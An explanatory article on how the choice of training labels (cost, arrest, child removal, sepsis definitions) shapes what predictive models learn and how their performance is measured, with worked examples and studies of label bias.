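# How the definition of training labels shapes predictive models, and how models game it

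## How a goal becomes a label and a label becomes a model

A predictive model is a computer program that takes recorded facts about a case and returns an estimate of something its user does not yet know. Lenders use such models to estimate the chance that a borrower will default, courts to estimate the chance of a new arrest, and hospitals to estimate which patients will fall seriously ill. Designers usually build them by supervised learning. They collect past cases with recorded answers, called labels, and a training program adjusts the model until its outputs come close to those labels.

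The label is usually a substitute for what the designers care about. A hospital wants to know which patients need help, for example, but its records have no column for need. Social scientists call a quantity like need a construct, meaning something that someone wants to know or bring about but often can't observe directly. Below, Y* denotes the construct, Y the label, and X the inputs, which are the facts about a case that the model receives.

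*The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) argues that supervised learning, which is used to build risk scores, is also at the core of language models, image generators and game-playing programs. In this account, these systems differ mainly in how much work it takes to produce the labels. A language model's labels come from its training text, because the correct answer at each position is the piece of text that appears there.

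### From a hospital's goal to a decision

*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) uses a hospital's care management programme to show how much has to be done to turn a goal into a working model. The programme gives extra support to high-risk patients. Places are limited, and the hospital wants to fill them with the patients in greatest need.

The construct is need, but to train a model the designers must replace it with a value that the records contain, such as next year's cost of care, the number of chronic conditions, or an emergency admission. Suppose they choose emergency admission and set Y to 1 if the patient has one within twelve months and to 0 otherwise. Y is a proxy label because it records admission rather than need. The inputs might be age, diagnoses, prescriptions, earlier admissions and the distance from home to hospital. After training, the model estimates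 each current patient's probability of admission, and the hospital enrols everyone above some cut-off.

The cut-off is a judgement about harms and benefits. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with a model for ovarian tumours. Surgeons who perform extensive surgery whenever the estimated probability of cancer reaches 10% accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. By the same reasoning, a hospital that enrols patients at 20% accepts enrolling up to four patients who are not later admitted for each one who is.

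In textbook measurement, an analyst defines the construct, designs a test for it, and then collects data. The fifteen data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed, eight in education and seven in healthcare, mostly had to start from data that already existed. They swapped one candidate outcome for another, or combined several, until the result seemed good enough on five criteria: validity, simplicity, predictability, portability and resource requirements. Data scientists can therefore drop a candidate label because models predict it poorly, even if it matches the construct more closely than its replacement. The interviews show that the label is itself a product of design, though fifteen are too few to establish how often a closer match is dropped for this reason.

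### Training, testing and the usual scores

Hardt and Recht's *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021) sets out the standard formalism. The designers have n labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and look for a function f that maps inputs to predictions. A loss function assigns a number to each mistake; squared loss, for instance, is (y − f(x))². The risk of f is its average loss over the whole population, and its empirical risk is its average loss over the n examples. Training means searching for an f with low empirical risk, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the small change to the model's parameters that would reduce the loss most.

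Low loss on the training examples proves little about how well a model will predict new cases, because a flexible model can fit the peculiarities of those examples. Designers therefore set some labelled cases aside, train the model on the rest, and score it on the ones they set aside. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this split as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on.

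Testing on held-out cases is unreliable if any information from those cases leaks into training. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give a teaching example with 60 random labels and 10,000 columns of noise, so no model can do better than chance on new cases. An analyst who picks the most promising columns using all 60 cases, and only then splits the data, measures 93.3% accuracy. Picking the columns separately for each split, using only its training portion, lowers the measured accuracy to 51.7%.

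For yes/no labels, most scores come from a table of four counts. In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 held-out patients had an emergency admission within the year.

| | Emergency admission (Y = 1) | No emergency admission (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 60 | 90 |
| Model does not flag the patient | 40 | 810 |

Precision is the share of flagged patients whose label is positive, here 40% (60 of 150). Sensitivity, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of positive cases that the model flags, here 60% (60 of 100). The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that it flags, here 10% (90 of 900). Accuracy is 87%, lower than the 90% that a model would reach by flagging nobody.

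Unlike those figures, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. The table's 100 positive and 900 negative cases form 90,000 such pairs. If the flag were the model's only output, the model would rank 48,600 pairs correctly and 3,600 incorrectly, and 37,800 would tie. Counting each tie as half a correct pair gives an AUROC of 0.75.

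AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is in effect the average precision over all alarm thresholds, weighted by the recall that each threshold adds. Here the flagged group contains 60% of the admissions, at a precision of 40%. To catch the other 40% of admissions, the hospital must flag everyone, which lowers precision to the prevalence, 10%. AUPRC is therefore 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.28.

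Now suppose the designers narrow the label's definition so that only 10 patients in 1,000 are positive, and the model keeps the same sensitivity and false-positive rate. The model now raises 6 true alarms and 99 false ones. Precision drops to about 6% and average precision to about 0.04, while AUROC stays at 0.75. Part of a model's apparent quality can therefore come from how common the label is.

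Specialists disagree about whether to prefer AUROC or AUPRC when the outcome is rare. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations by the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, favours AUPRC because many easy negative cases can make AUROC misleadingly high. Van Calster and colleagues reply that AUPRC, unlike AUROC, has no clear meaning because it mixes ranking ability with prevalence. Their argument is stronger for comparing models trained on labels of different frequency, since a change in AUPRC may reflect only the change in frequency.

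AUROC does not measure how well a model performs at a particular cut-off. Dividing every predicted probability by 100 would not change a model's AUROC, but hardly any patient would then cross the cut-off. Hardt and Recht plot two models with the same AUROC, one of which catches up to 80% of positive cases at a false-positive rate below 10%, while the other catches only 50%. A hospital that uses one fixed cut-off therefore also needs to know the model's precision and sensitivity at that cut-off.

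### What a perfectly trained model predicts

Suppose that training succeeds completely, with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any rule. Nothing then ties the prediction for one kind of patient to the prediction for another, so one can minimise the loss separately for each value of the inputs. Take ten patients with identical records, three of whom have an emergency admission. If the model predicts c for all of them, the average squared error is

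0.3(1 − c)² + 0.7c².

The average squared error is 0.30 at c = 0, 0.25 at c = 0.5, and reaches its minimum of 0.21 at c = 0.3. The best prediction is the average label among patients who have the same inputs to the model. Mathematicians write this average as E[Y|X], the conditional expectation of Y given X.

The general proof, which *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) gives in a few lines, adds and subtracts E[Y|X] inside the square. The cross term averages to zero, which leaves

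E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − E[Y|X])²] + E[(E[Y|X] − f(X))²].

The quantity E[(Y − E[Y|X])²] is the variation in the label that the inputs cannot account for, and it does not depend on f. The designers can only shrink the distance between f(X) and E[Y|X], which is zero exactly when they are equal. For a yes/no label, *cc-Shapley* (2026) states that the same result holds when the loss function is cross-entropy, which most classifiers use, rather than squared error: the best model outputs the probability that Y = 1 given the inputs.

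Y* appears nowhere in the derivation. To see what follows, put need on the same scale as the label and write the label as need plus an error, Y = Y* + e. Then

E[Y|X] = E[Y*|X] + E[e|X].

If the error averages to zero for every kind of patient, it is noise, and with enough data a model trained on Y matches one trained on Y*. An average error that differs between kinds of patient is label bias, and even a model that predicts Y perfectly reproduces it. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) derives the corresponding result for linear regression, where error uncorrelated with the inputs and the true outcome leaves the expected solution unchanged, but correlated error systematically distorts the predictions.

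In an invented example, 30 of every 100 patients need extra care, whether they live near the hospital or an hour away. Only patients in need have emergency admissions, and there are 27 admissions per 100 near patients but 15 per 100 distant ones, because some distant patients never reach the hospital. If distance is the only input, a perfect model of admissions assigns 0.27 to near patients and 0.15 to distant ones, so near patients get places in the programme first. If the records missed need at the same rate in both groups, the scores would still be too low, but they would be equal, as they should be.

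Held-out testing does not expose the problem, because a model that gives the correct probability of need scores worse on the test. With equal numbers from each group, the model that gives 0.27 and 0.15 has an average squared error of about 0.162 against the label, while a model that gives everyone the correct probability, 0.30, has an error of 0.174.

### The step that held-out data can check

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, split predictive modelling into two steps. The measurement model is the rule that turns available records into a stand-in for the construct. The prediction model is the function that estimates this stand-in from the inputs available at the time of the decision. In the hospital, the measurement model is the rule "count a patient as in need if an emergency admission follows within twelve months", and the prediction model is the trained program.

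Held-out data can test the prediction model, because each held-out patient has a recorded Y to compare with the prediction, but not the measurement model, because Y* is missing from the held-out rows as well as the training rows. Strong performance on the label is therefore not enough to support a claim about the construct, and adding more patients without a recorded Y* does not change this.

Every project has a measurement model, even if nobody has written it down. Using a column of data as the label means assuming that Y* = Y. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed methods for combining human judgement with model predictions and found five that made this assumption. Supporting a measurement model takes other kinds of evidence, such as whether predictions of one proxy also track other outcomes that experts connect with the construct. The hospital could also ask physicians to examine a sample of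 patients and judge their need, which would give it a second, perhaps better, measurement with its own assumptions.

In the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that helps separate the two steps, Chouldechova and colleagues ask what concerns would remain if a model predicted the label perfectly. A model that perfectly predicted emergency admissions would still miss patients who need care but never reach the hospital. It would also flag patients whose admissions no extra support could prevent.

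### Two gaps

A model that predicts its label well can still fail its purpose if the label differs from the construct it is meant to measure. It can also fail if it learns a different rule from the one its designers had in mind, even when the label is flawless.

Suppose the hospital has two sites that use different laboratory equipment, and one site takes the sickest patients. A model that its designers expect to pick up signs of illness may instead pick up traces of the equipment, which reveal the site and so predict admission quite well. Baygin and colleagues list device settings, reconstruction software, laboratory reference ranges and referral patterns among the details that can encode a site indirectly, even after its name is removed from the data. Such an input pattern is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the data at hand, but not for the reason the designers assume.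 A model can learn a shortcut even when training succeeds, because if equipment traces are among the inputs and carry information about admission, E[Y|X] depends on them whether or not they reflect a cause of admission.

The gaps need different checks. To look for a shortcut, the designers can test the model in a new setting while keeping the same label definition. Baygin and colleagues recommend holding out whole centres when the model is meant for new ones, and a sharp drop in performance at an unseen site is a warning that the model relied on local traces. This test can miss label bias. If distant patients at a third hospital also fail to reach the emergency department, the model's predictions will agree with that hospital's labels too, and the score will stay high. Either gap can lead to specification gaming, in which a model scores highly on the stated criterion through behaviour its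 designers did not intend.

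## Labels that measure something other than the goal

Testing a model at a new hospital can miss label bias, so designers also have to examine the label itself, and knowing what kinds of error to look for helps them do that.

Common proxy labels include spending as a measure of medical need, arrest as a measure of offending, and removal from the home as a measure of child maltreatment. A proxy does not always mislead. If a hospital spent exactly 1,000 dollars per unit of need on every patient, ranking patients by spending would also rank them by need.

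Conversely, a label can be biased, meaning systematically wrong, without being a proxy. If the blood-pressure cuffs on one ward all read ten points too high, the records still contain what the doctors want to know, which is blood pressure, but they overstate it for every patient on that ward.

Random label noise affects all patients alike. Suppose a clerk flips one in ten yes/no labels at random. Among patients whose true risk is 30%, the recorded rate becomes 34% (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), and among those whose true risk is 60%, it becomes 58%. The rates move closer together but keep their order, so with enough data a model still ranks the patients correctly. Errors that fall mainly on one group, such as missing admissions for distant patients, can change that order.

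### A risk score trained on cost

A well-known case of label bias comes from care management programmes like the one in the hospital example. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that large US health systems use to choose patients for such programmes. By industry estimates, similar tools score roughly 200 million people a year. Outside researchers can seldom see what a proprietary model predicts, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, and records of what later happened to the patients.

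The data came from primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The main sample contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White and gave no other race or ethnicity. All were insured. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored at or above the 97th percentile, and it referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors for consideration.

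The algorithm's inputs were a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar average costs. At the median score, the averages were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. A score is calibrated across groups if the average outcome at every score level is the same in each group. By that standard, this score was close to unbiased as a predictor of spending.

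When Obermeyer and colleagues compared the risk scores with illness instead of spending, the scores were no longer calibrated across race. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients. A count of conditions includes only those that doctors have diagnosed, so it could share some of the faults of a spending record. The team therefore also compared laboratory results and vital signs. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse blood-sugar control, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia, so it is hard to attribute the gap to diagnosis codes alone.

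The explanation is that the hospital spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost 1,801 dollars less per year. The difference was 1,144 dollars among patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had fewer inpatient operations and specialist visits, and more of their costs came from emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that insurance does not remove, such as transport, work and child care, and to patients' dealings with doctors. In a randomised trial they cite, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when they saw a Black doctor.

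A comparison of average scores would not have exposed this. Black patients in the sample had slightly higher scores than White patients (the 52nd percentile against the 50th on average) and higher average costs (8,442 dollars against 7,540). But they were also much sicker, averaging 1.90 active conditions against 1.20, and their higher costs did not fully reflect how much sicker they were.

To estimate the effect on admissions, the team ran a simulation that repeatedly replaced a White patient above the algorithm's cut-off with a sicker Black patient from below it, until Black and White patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of patients automatically identified for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Because the swaps used patients' actual conditions in the outcome year, which no model can know in advance, 46.5% is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast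 of what a better model would achieve.

### Changing only the label

Retraining gives a more realistic estimate. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of their data, using the same method and excluding race as an input, and tested them on the remaining third. One model predicted total costs, another avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. For each model, the table shows what share of all costs and illness the highest-scoring 3% of patients accounted for, and what share of those patients were Black.

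| Training label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own label, so a comparison scored on total costs would favor the model trained on total costs. Obermeyer and colleagues stress that the three models differ little in predictive performance compared with the near doubling of the Black share. That is fair for avoidable costs, where the model trained on chronic conditions comes within half a percentage point of the one trained on total costs. But it understates the difference in illness, because the top group chosen by the chronic-conditions model contains 14.8% of all active conditions, about 41% more than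 the 10.5% in the group chosen by the total-costs model.

Doctors decided many of the enrolments and so could have corrected the score, but they changed little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random within each percentile of the score, at the hospital's actual enrolment rates, would have given 18.3%, which is not significantly different (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each percentile would have given 26.9%.

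The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the sample, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity, at least as measured by counts of conditions. It does not show whether patients selected by the new score became healthier.

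### Perfect prediction of the wrong quantity

Such a gap can arise without any prediction error. In an invented example, two groups of patients have the same distribution of need, but a hospital spends 1,000 dollars per unit of need on group A and 750 on group B. The model predicts every patient's spending exactly, and the programme admits anyone whose predicted spending is at least 5,000 dollars.

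Patients in group A qualify at a need of 5, because 5 × 1,000 = 5,000. Patients in group B qualify at a need of 5,000 / 750, or about 6.67. If need is spread evenly from 0 to 10 in both groups, the programme admits half of group A and a third of group B. A patient in group B with a need of 6 is turned away while a healthier patient in group A is admitted. A better algorithm can't fix this, because the model already predicts its label without error.

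*On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that this mechanism, in which a model is trained to predict a label A when the goal is B, is harder to detect than other sources of algorithmic bias. The example suggests why, since the model predicts A perfectly and testing it against A would show no error.

Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) proposed the Oracle Test in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening decisions*. The test is to imagine that a model predicts its label perfectly and consider what concerns would remain. The paper describes a model for the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. The model gives screeners a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that, if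 they investigate, the child will be removed from home within two years.

A perfect predictor, or oracle, would remove some of the designers' worries, because it would not make errors like the one Chouldechova and colleagues found when they rebuilt the deployed model and checked its calibration. Among children with the top score, 50% of Black children were later removed from home, compared with 30% of White children.

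Other worries would remain even if a model predicted removal from home perfectly. Removal is a proxy for severe maltreatment, and if reporting and investigation differ by race, it may track maltreatment more closely for some families than for others. The decision to investigate may also properly depend on things besides the risk of removal. A perfect prediction would still come without reasons, and a caseworker couldn't learn from it whether help would prevent the removal. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the proxy problem arguably even bigger in criminal justice, where the concern is reoffending but the label is rearrest.

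The test can't show how serious the remaining concerns are. Finding that out for the hospital algorithm required a second set of measurements, and Allegheny County has no equally direct record of maltreatment to compare with the removals.

### When more information makes the prediction worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that giving a model more inputs can make its predictions worse when there is label bias. Designers often include every input they have because they expect useful information to improve the predictions and useless information to do no harm.

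In the spending example, predicting spending more accurately can widen the gap between the two groups' cut-offs. Suppose the groups are the same size and the records include a severity score that equals need. A model given only this score predicts 875 dollars per unit of need for everyone. It gets every patient's spending wrong, but it admits both groups at the same need, about 5.71. If the designers add past spending, the model can identify the patients who receive 750 dollars per unit. Its spending predictions become perfect, but the cut-offs separate again, to 6.67 for those patients and 5 for the other group.

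The general result takes a few lines. Let X be the inputs a model already has and Z the extra one. With unlimited data, the simple model predicts f(X) = E[Y|X] and the complex model predicts f(X, Z) = E[Y|X, Z]. Write d for the adjustment that the extra input produces:

d = f(X, Z) − f(X).

Among people with the same X, the adjustments average to zero, since Z only redistributes predictions around the group's mean. Now take any target T and subtract the simple model's squared error from the complex model's:

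(f(X) + d − T)² − (f(X) − T)² = d² + 2d·f(X) − 2dT.

The middle term averages to zero, because f(X) is the same for everyone with the same X. The average change in error is therefore

E[d²] − 2E[dT].

If T is the label Y, then E[dY] = E[d²], because the average label among people with the same X and Z is f(X) + d. The change is then −E[d²], so adding an input never worsens the prediction of the label, and improves it whenever the predictions change.

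If T is the construct Y*, the change is E[d²] − 2E[dY*], and E[dY*] need not equal E[d²]. The extra input helps only if E[dY*] is more than half of E[d²]. If the adjustments are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the construct, the complex model is worse.

The usual advice holds when the label is the construct plus independent noise. The appendix to the paper's 2023 preprint proves that, in this case, a model that uses all the inputs predicts the construct at least as well as one that leaves some out. In the notation above, the noise is uncorrelated with d, so E[dY*] again equals E[d²].

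Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also give a simpler condition for leaving out an input, Z, which applies when the complex model's prediction is linear in Z. Omitting Z improves the prediction of the construct if, among people who are alike on X, Z on average rises with the label but falls with the construct, or the reverse. This is because the model adjusts for Z in the direction that fits the label, which is the wrong direction for the construct. Omitting Z also improves the prediction if Z has no average relationship with the construct among these people. In the published paper, they write that the two relationships often have opposite signs when Z is only weakly correlated with the construct, and Z and the construct both directly cause the label.

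### Arrest as a label for offending

Neighbourhood can be an input of this kind. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but they can observe only arrests and convictions, and arrests depend partly on where the police are. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a Seattle study which found that concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing the same. Another study estimated actual speeding from mobile phone movements and found that the rate of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after accounting for how much people sped.

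If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably offended less, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If past behaviour is a guide, that person is also less likely to offend in future, yet may be more likely to be arrested. A model trained on arrests will use the neighbourhood to raise the person's risk score.

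Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this story into equations. Past and future arrests each depend on the level of policing, with weight 0.4, on behaviour in the same period, also with weight 0.4, and on chance. Past and future behaviour are correlated. A further parameter, β, sets how strongly the neighbourhood influences behaviour. All variables have mean 0 and variance 1, so predicting 0 for everyone gives an average squared error of 1. The simple model uses past arrests, and the complex model adds the neighbourhood. Solving the equations for three values of β gives these average squared errors:

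| β | Future arrests: simple | Future arrests: complex | Future behaviour: simple | Future behaviour: complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The complex model, which includes the neighbourhood as an extra input, always predicts arrests better than the simple model. But when the neighbourhood has no influence on behaviour, the complex model predicts behaviour worse than a model that gives everybody the same score. Poor scaling doesn't fully explain this, because the correlation between its predictions and future behaviour is 0.03, compared with 0.16 for the simple model. At β = 0.2, the neighbourhood is positively related to both arrests and behaviour among people with the same record, yet including it still makes predictions of behaviour worse. Opposite signs are therefore enough to justify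 leaving an input out, but an input can also do harm when the signs match. By β = 0.4, the neighbourhood carries just enough information about behaviour to be worth including.

Real arrest data cannot show which row of the table applies. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county, with actual rearrests as the label, but they had to simulate the offending. The model without location predicted the simulated offences better when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, and the model with location did better when they assumed that such people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Designers often leave the choice of inputs to the training program, but here the choice depends on an assumption about crime and policing that cannot be tested with the arrest records.

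For the care management programme, one measure closer to health need than cost is whether a patient has at least three chronic diseases in the following year. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the hospital data, released by Obermeyer and colleagues, to train two models to predict future costs. One model had 150 inputs, and the other had 128 because it left out past spending and demographic facts such as age, sex and race. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model enrolled more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients. Since both models predicted costs, leaving out some inputs can undo part of the harm from a biased label even when the label stays the same.

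### Are proxies defensible?

The case for the cost label is better than the results might suggest. Insurers record spending in full, and sicker patients tend to cost more. Care management aims partly to reduce costs, so patients with high future costs plausibly have the most to gain from it. The manufacturer's choice was not unusual either, since the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues accept most of this and call the choice of cost reasonable.

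They reply that the programmes work by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, not by reducing all costs, and that they increase spending on things like primary care and help at home. Avoidable costs or active conditions would therefore be better labels, and both were available in the same records. A label can correlate highly with need across all patients and still understate it for one group, as cost did here.

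A broader defence is that every label is a proxy to some degree. No single measure captures all of health. The count of chronic conditions that revealed the cost label's bias is itself only a partial record of health, and even a perfect measure of need would not show who benefits most from extra care. The defence is therefore right that designers can't find one correct label, but some labels are still better than others. The useful comparison is among the available labels, based on whether their errors fall more heavily on some people than on others.

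Which label is closer to the goal also depends on what the model is meant to measure. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a model to read knee X-rays using patients' reported pain as the label instead of radiologists' grades. A model trained on the grades learns to reproduce the radiologists' judgement, so it misses whatever the grading scale leaves out. A model trained on pain can detect painful features of the knee that don't count towards the grade. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite this study and the one on hospital costs as evidence that training on the true outcome where feasible can reduce racial inequities and improve performance. Reported pain is the more direct label for finding out who is suffering, but it is a proxy for joint damage, since pain can have other causes.

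Allegheny County's designers chose removal from home as the label partly because they judged it a good proxy for severe maltreatment. In addition, the screeners who see the score do not decide whether a child is removed, which lowers the risk that they bring about the outcome the model predicts. An alternative label, whether someone reports the family again, worked less well. People make repeat reports for many reasons, and when the county reviewed the scores based on this label, it found them a poor guide to which cases deserved investigation.

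The strength of the defence depends on what else the designers could have measured. The hospital's designers had better labels in the same records and could easily have switched to one. No comparable record of offending exists. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest obtaining the true outcome for a small subset of people where possible, even if there are too few to train on, and otherwise testing whether the choice of inputs holds up under a range of plausible assumptions. Statistical checks against several proxies can also help. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns that when an evaluation treats one proxy as the construct, the result can depend heavily on which proxy it uses. Until a court has such evidence, a score trained on arrests supports claims only about the risk of arrest, and a judge who reads it as the risk of crime is adding an assumption about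 policing.

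## How definitions, time windows and questions change the label

Designers who agree on a construct must still decide what counts as a positive case and when it begins. If people supply the labels, the designers must also decide whom to ask and how to word the question. Any of these choices can produce a definition effect, a change in what a model learns or in its measured performance that comes only from changing the definition of the label or score. To isolate such an effect, researchers must hold everything else fixed.

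### One sepsis model, three definitions

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. No single laboratory test determines whether a patient has it, so researchers usually compute the label from rules that combine evidence of infection with evidence of organ dysfunction. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored one model against three such rules.

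The model comes from Epic, a company that sells hospital record systems, and estimates sepsis risk from vital signs, laboratory results, medications and other records. The team trained it on about 250,000 hospital visits from early 2023, using the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, and then ran it on 198,494 visits to one US health system between March and August 2024. The model produced a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, but clinicians never saw the scores, so it could not influence treatment decisions.

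Each definition fixes both who has sepsis and when it begins, a moment that researchers call time zero.

- Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, is the most common choice in research. Time zero is the earliest qualifying culture (a laboratory test for microbes) or antibiotic treatment.
- SEP-1 is the basis of a quality measure that US hospitals have to report. Time zero is the point at which a patient has organ dysfunction and at least two signs of widespread inflammation, such as fever and a fast heart rate.
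- The Adult Sepsis Event, or ASE, is a definition that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for tracking sepsis across hospitals. It covers patients who have organ dysfunction and receive sustained antibiotic treatment. Time zero is the earliest qualifying culture, antibiotic treatment or organ dysfunction.

Suppose a patient meets both Sepsis-3 and SEP-1. A nurse takes blood for a culture at 10:00, and inflammation and organ dysfunction appear at 14:00. An alarm from the model at 12:00 would be two hours late under Sepsis-3 and two hours early under SEP-1.

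The table shows how the same model fared under each definition. Lead time is how long before time zero the score crossed the cut-off.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| Median time from arrival to time zero | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Precision at a balanced cut-off | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
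| Median lead time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model performed best on Sepsis-3. Its AUPRC and precision were best on that definition, but its AUROC and lead time were better on SEP-1.

Incidence explains much of the conflict because a rarer label lowers precision and AUPRC but not AUROC, as in the earlier hospital example. At the balanced cut-off for Sepsis-3, the model caught 82.4% of cases with a false-positive rate of 19.3%. If those rates are rounded to 80% and 20%, the model would raise 2,320 true alarms and 19,420 false ones among 100,000 visits with an incidence of 2.9%, for a precision of 10.7%. At an incidence of 1.2%, it would raise 960 true alarms and 19,760 false ones, for a precision of 4.6%.

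One way to allow for this is to compare the model's AUPRC with that of a random ranking, which roughly equals the incidence. The model's AUPRC is about 8 times that level for Sepsis-3, 13 times for SEP-1 and 6 times for ASE, so SEP-1 again comes first. Incidence can't explain the poor result for ASE, because ASE cases are more common than SEP-1 cases but the model's precision is lower for ASE.

Timing may be part of the reason. For each visit, the evaluation uses the highest score before time zero, or before discharge if the patient never meets the definition. ASE patients reach time zero a median of 1.7 hours after arrival. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so it has about seven chances to flag a typical ASE patient, compared with about 23 for a typical SEP-1 patient. The typical SEP-1 patient also shows clear signs of illness by time zero. The study did not test this explanation.

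The definitions also differ in which patients they can include. Of the 135,163 visits in which patients went home from the emergency department, 374 met Sepsis-3, 44 met SEP-1 and only 6 met ASE, probably because few of these patients have a record of sustained antibiotic treatment. Most of these visits were easy to classify as negative. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, AUROC was much lower under every definition, at 0.75 for Sepsis-3, 0.84 for SEP-1 and 0.69 for ASE.

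Dutta and colleagues scored a single trained model, so their comparison shows how a definition changes measured performance, not how it changes what a model learns. It also doesn't establish which definition is closest to true sepsis. Sepsis-3 was designed to predict which patients with suspected infection would do badly, and its infection criteria catch more true infections than ASE's but also produce more false positives. A hospital that wants early warnings and an agency that wants stable national counts could reasonably choose different definitions. Whichever they choose, some of the records that define sepsis are also inputs to the model.

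### Where the time window starts and ends

Even under one definition, the label depends on the period it covers. The Sepsis-3 results in the table cover sepsis that begins at any point in a visit. When Dutta and colleagues tested how well each 15-minute score predicted sepsis onset within the next 8 hours, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.84. With a 24-hour window, AUPRC was 0.05, compared with 0.24 for whole visits. Positive labels are much rarer with these windows because most individual scores are not followed by sepsis within a day.

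Designers can also start the positive label earlier to reward earlier alarms. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* (Moor, Rieck and colleagues, 2021) describes a public competition in which the organisers labelled time points as positive from six hours before onset. An alarm raised five hours before onset would match that label, but would count as false if the label began at onset.

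Many studies train a model on data from the hours before sepsis begins. Patients who never develop sepsis have no onset, so the studies must choose comparable hours for them. If they use the hours before discharge, the task becomes too easy, because patients about to leave intensive care are usually stable. Moor and colleagues reviewed one study in which performance dropped drastically when the team stopped using those hours.

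The alternatives are to assign each comparison patient an artificial onset at a random time, at the same number of hours after admission as a sepsis patient's onset, or at the same fraction of the stay. Suppose one patient develops sepsis 30 hours into a 40-hour stay, and the comparison patient stays for 80 hours. Matching by hours puts the artificial onset at hour 30, while matching by fraction puts it at hour 60. Moor and colleagues favour matching by hours to stop a model from exploiting differences in length of stay. Of the 22 intensive-care studies they reviewed, 16 gave no details of how they matched onsets.

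Such choices make it hard to know what a named definition means in practice. Two of the reviewed studies applied Sepsis-3 to patients aged 15 and over in the same public database, MIMIC-III, but one counted 1,840 sepsis cases and the other 570. Other selection rules may account for some of the difference, but readers often cannot check, because 19 of the 21 studies that computed their labels did not publish the code they used.

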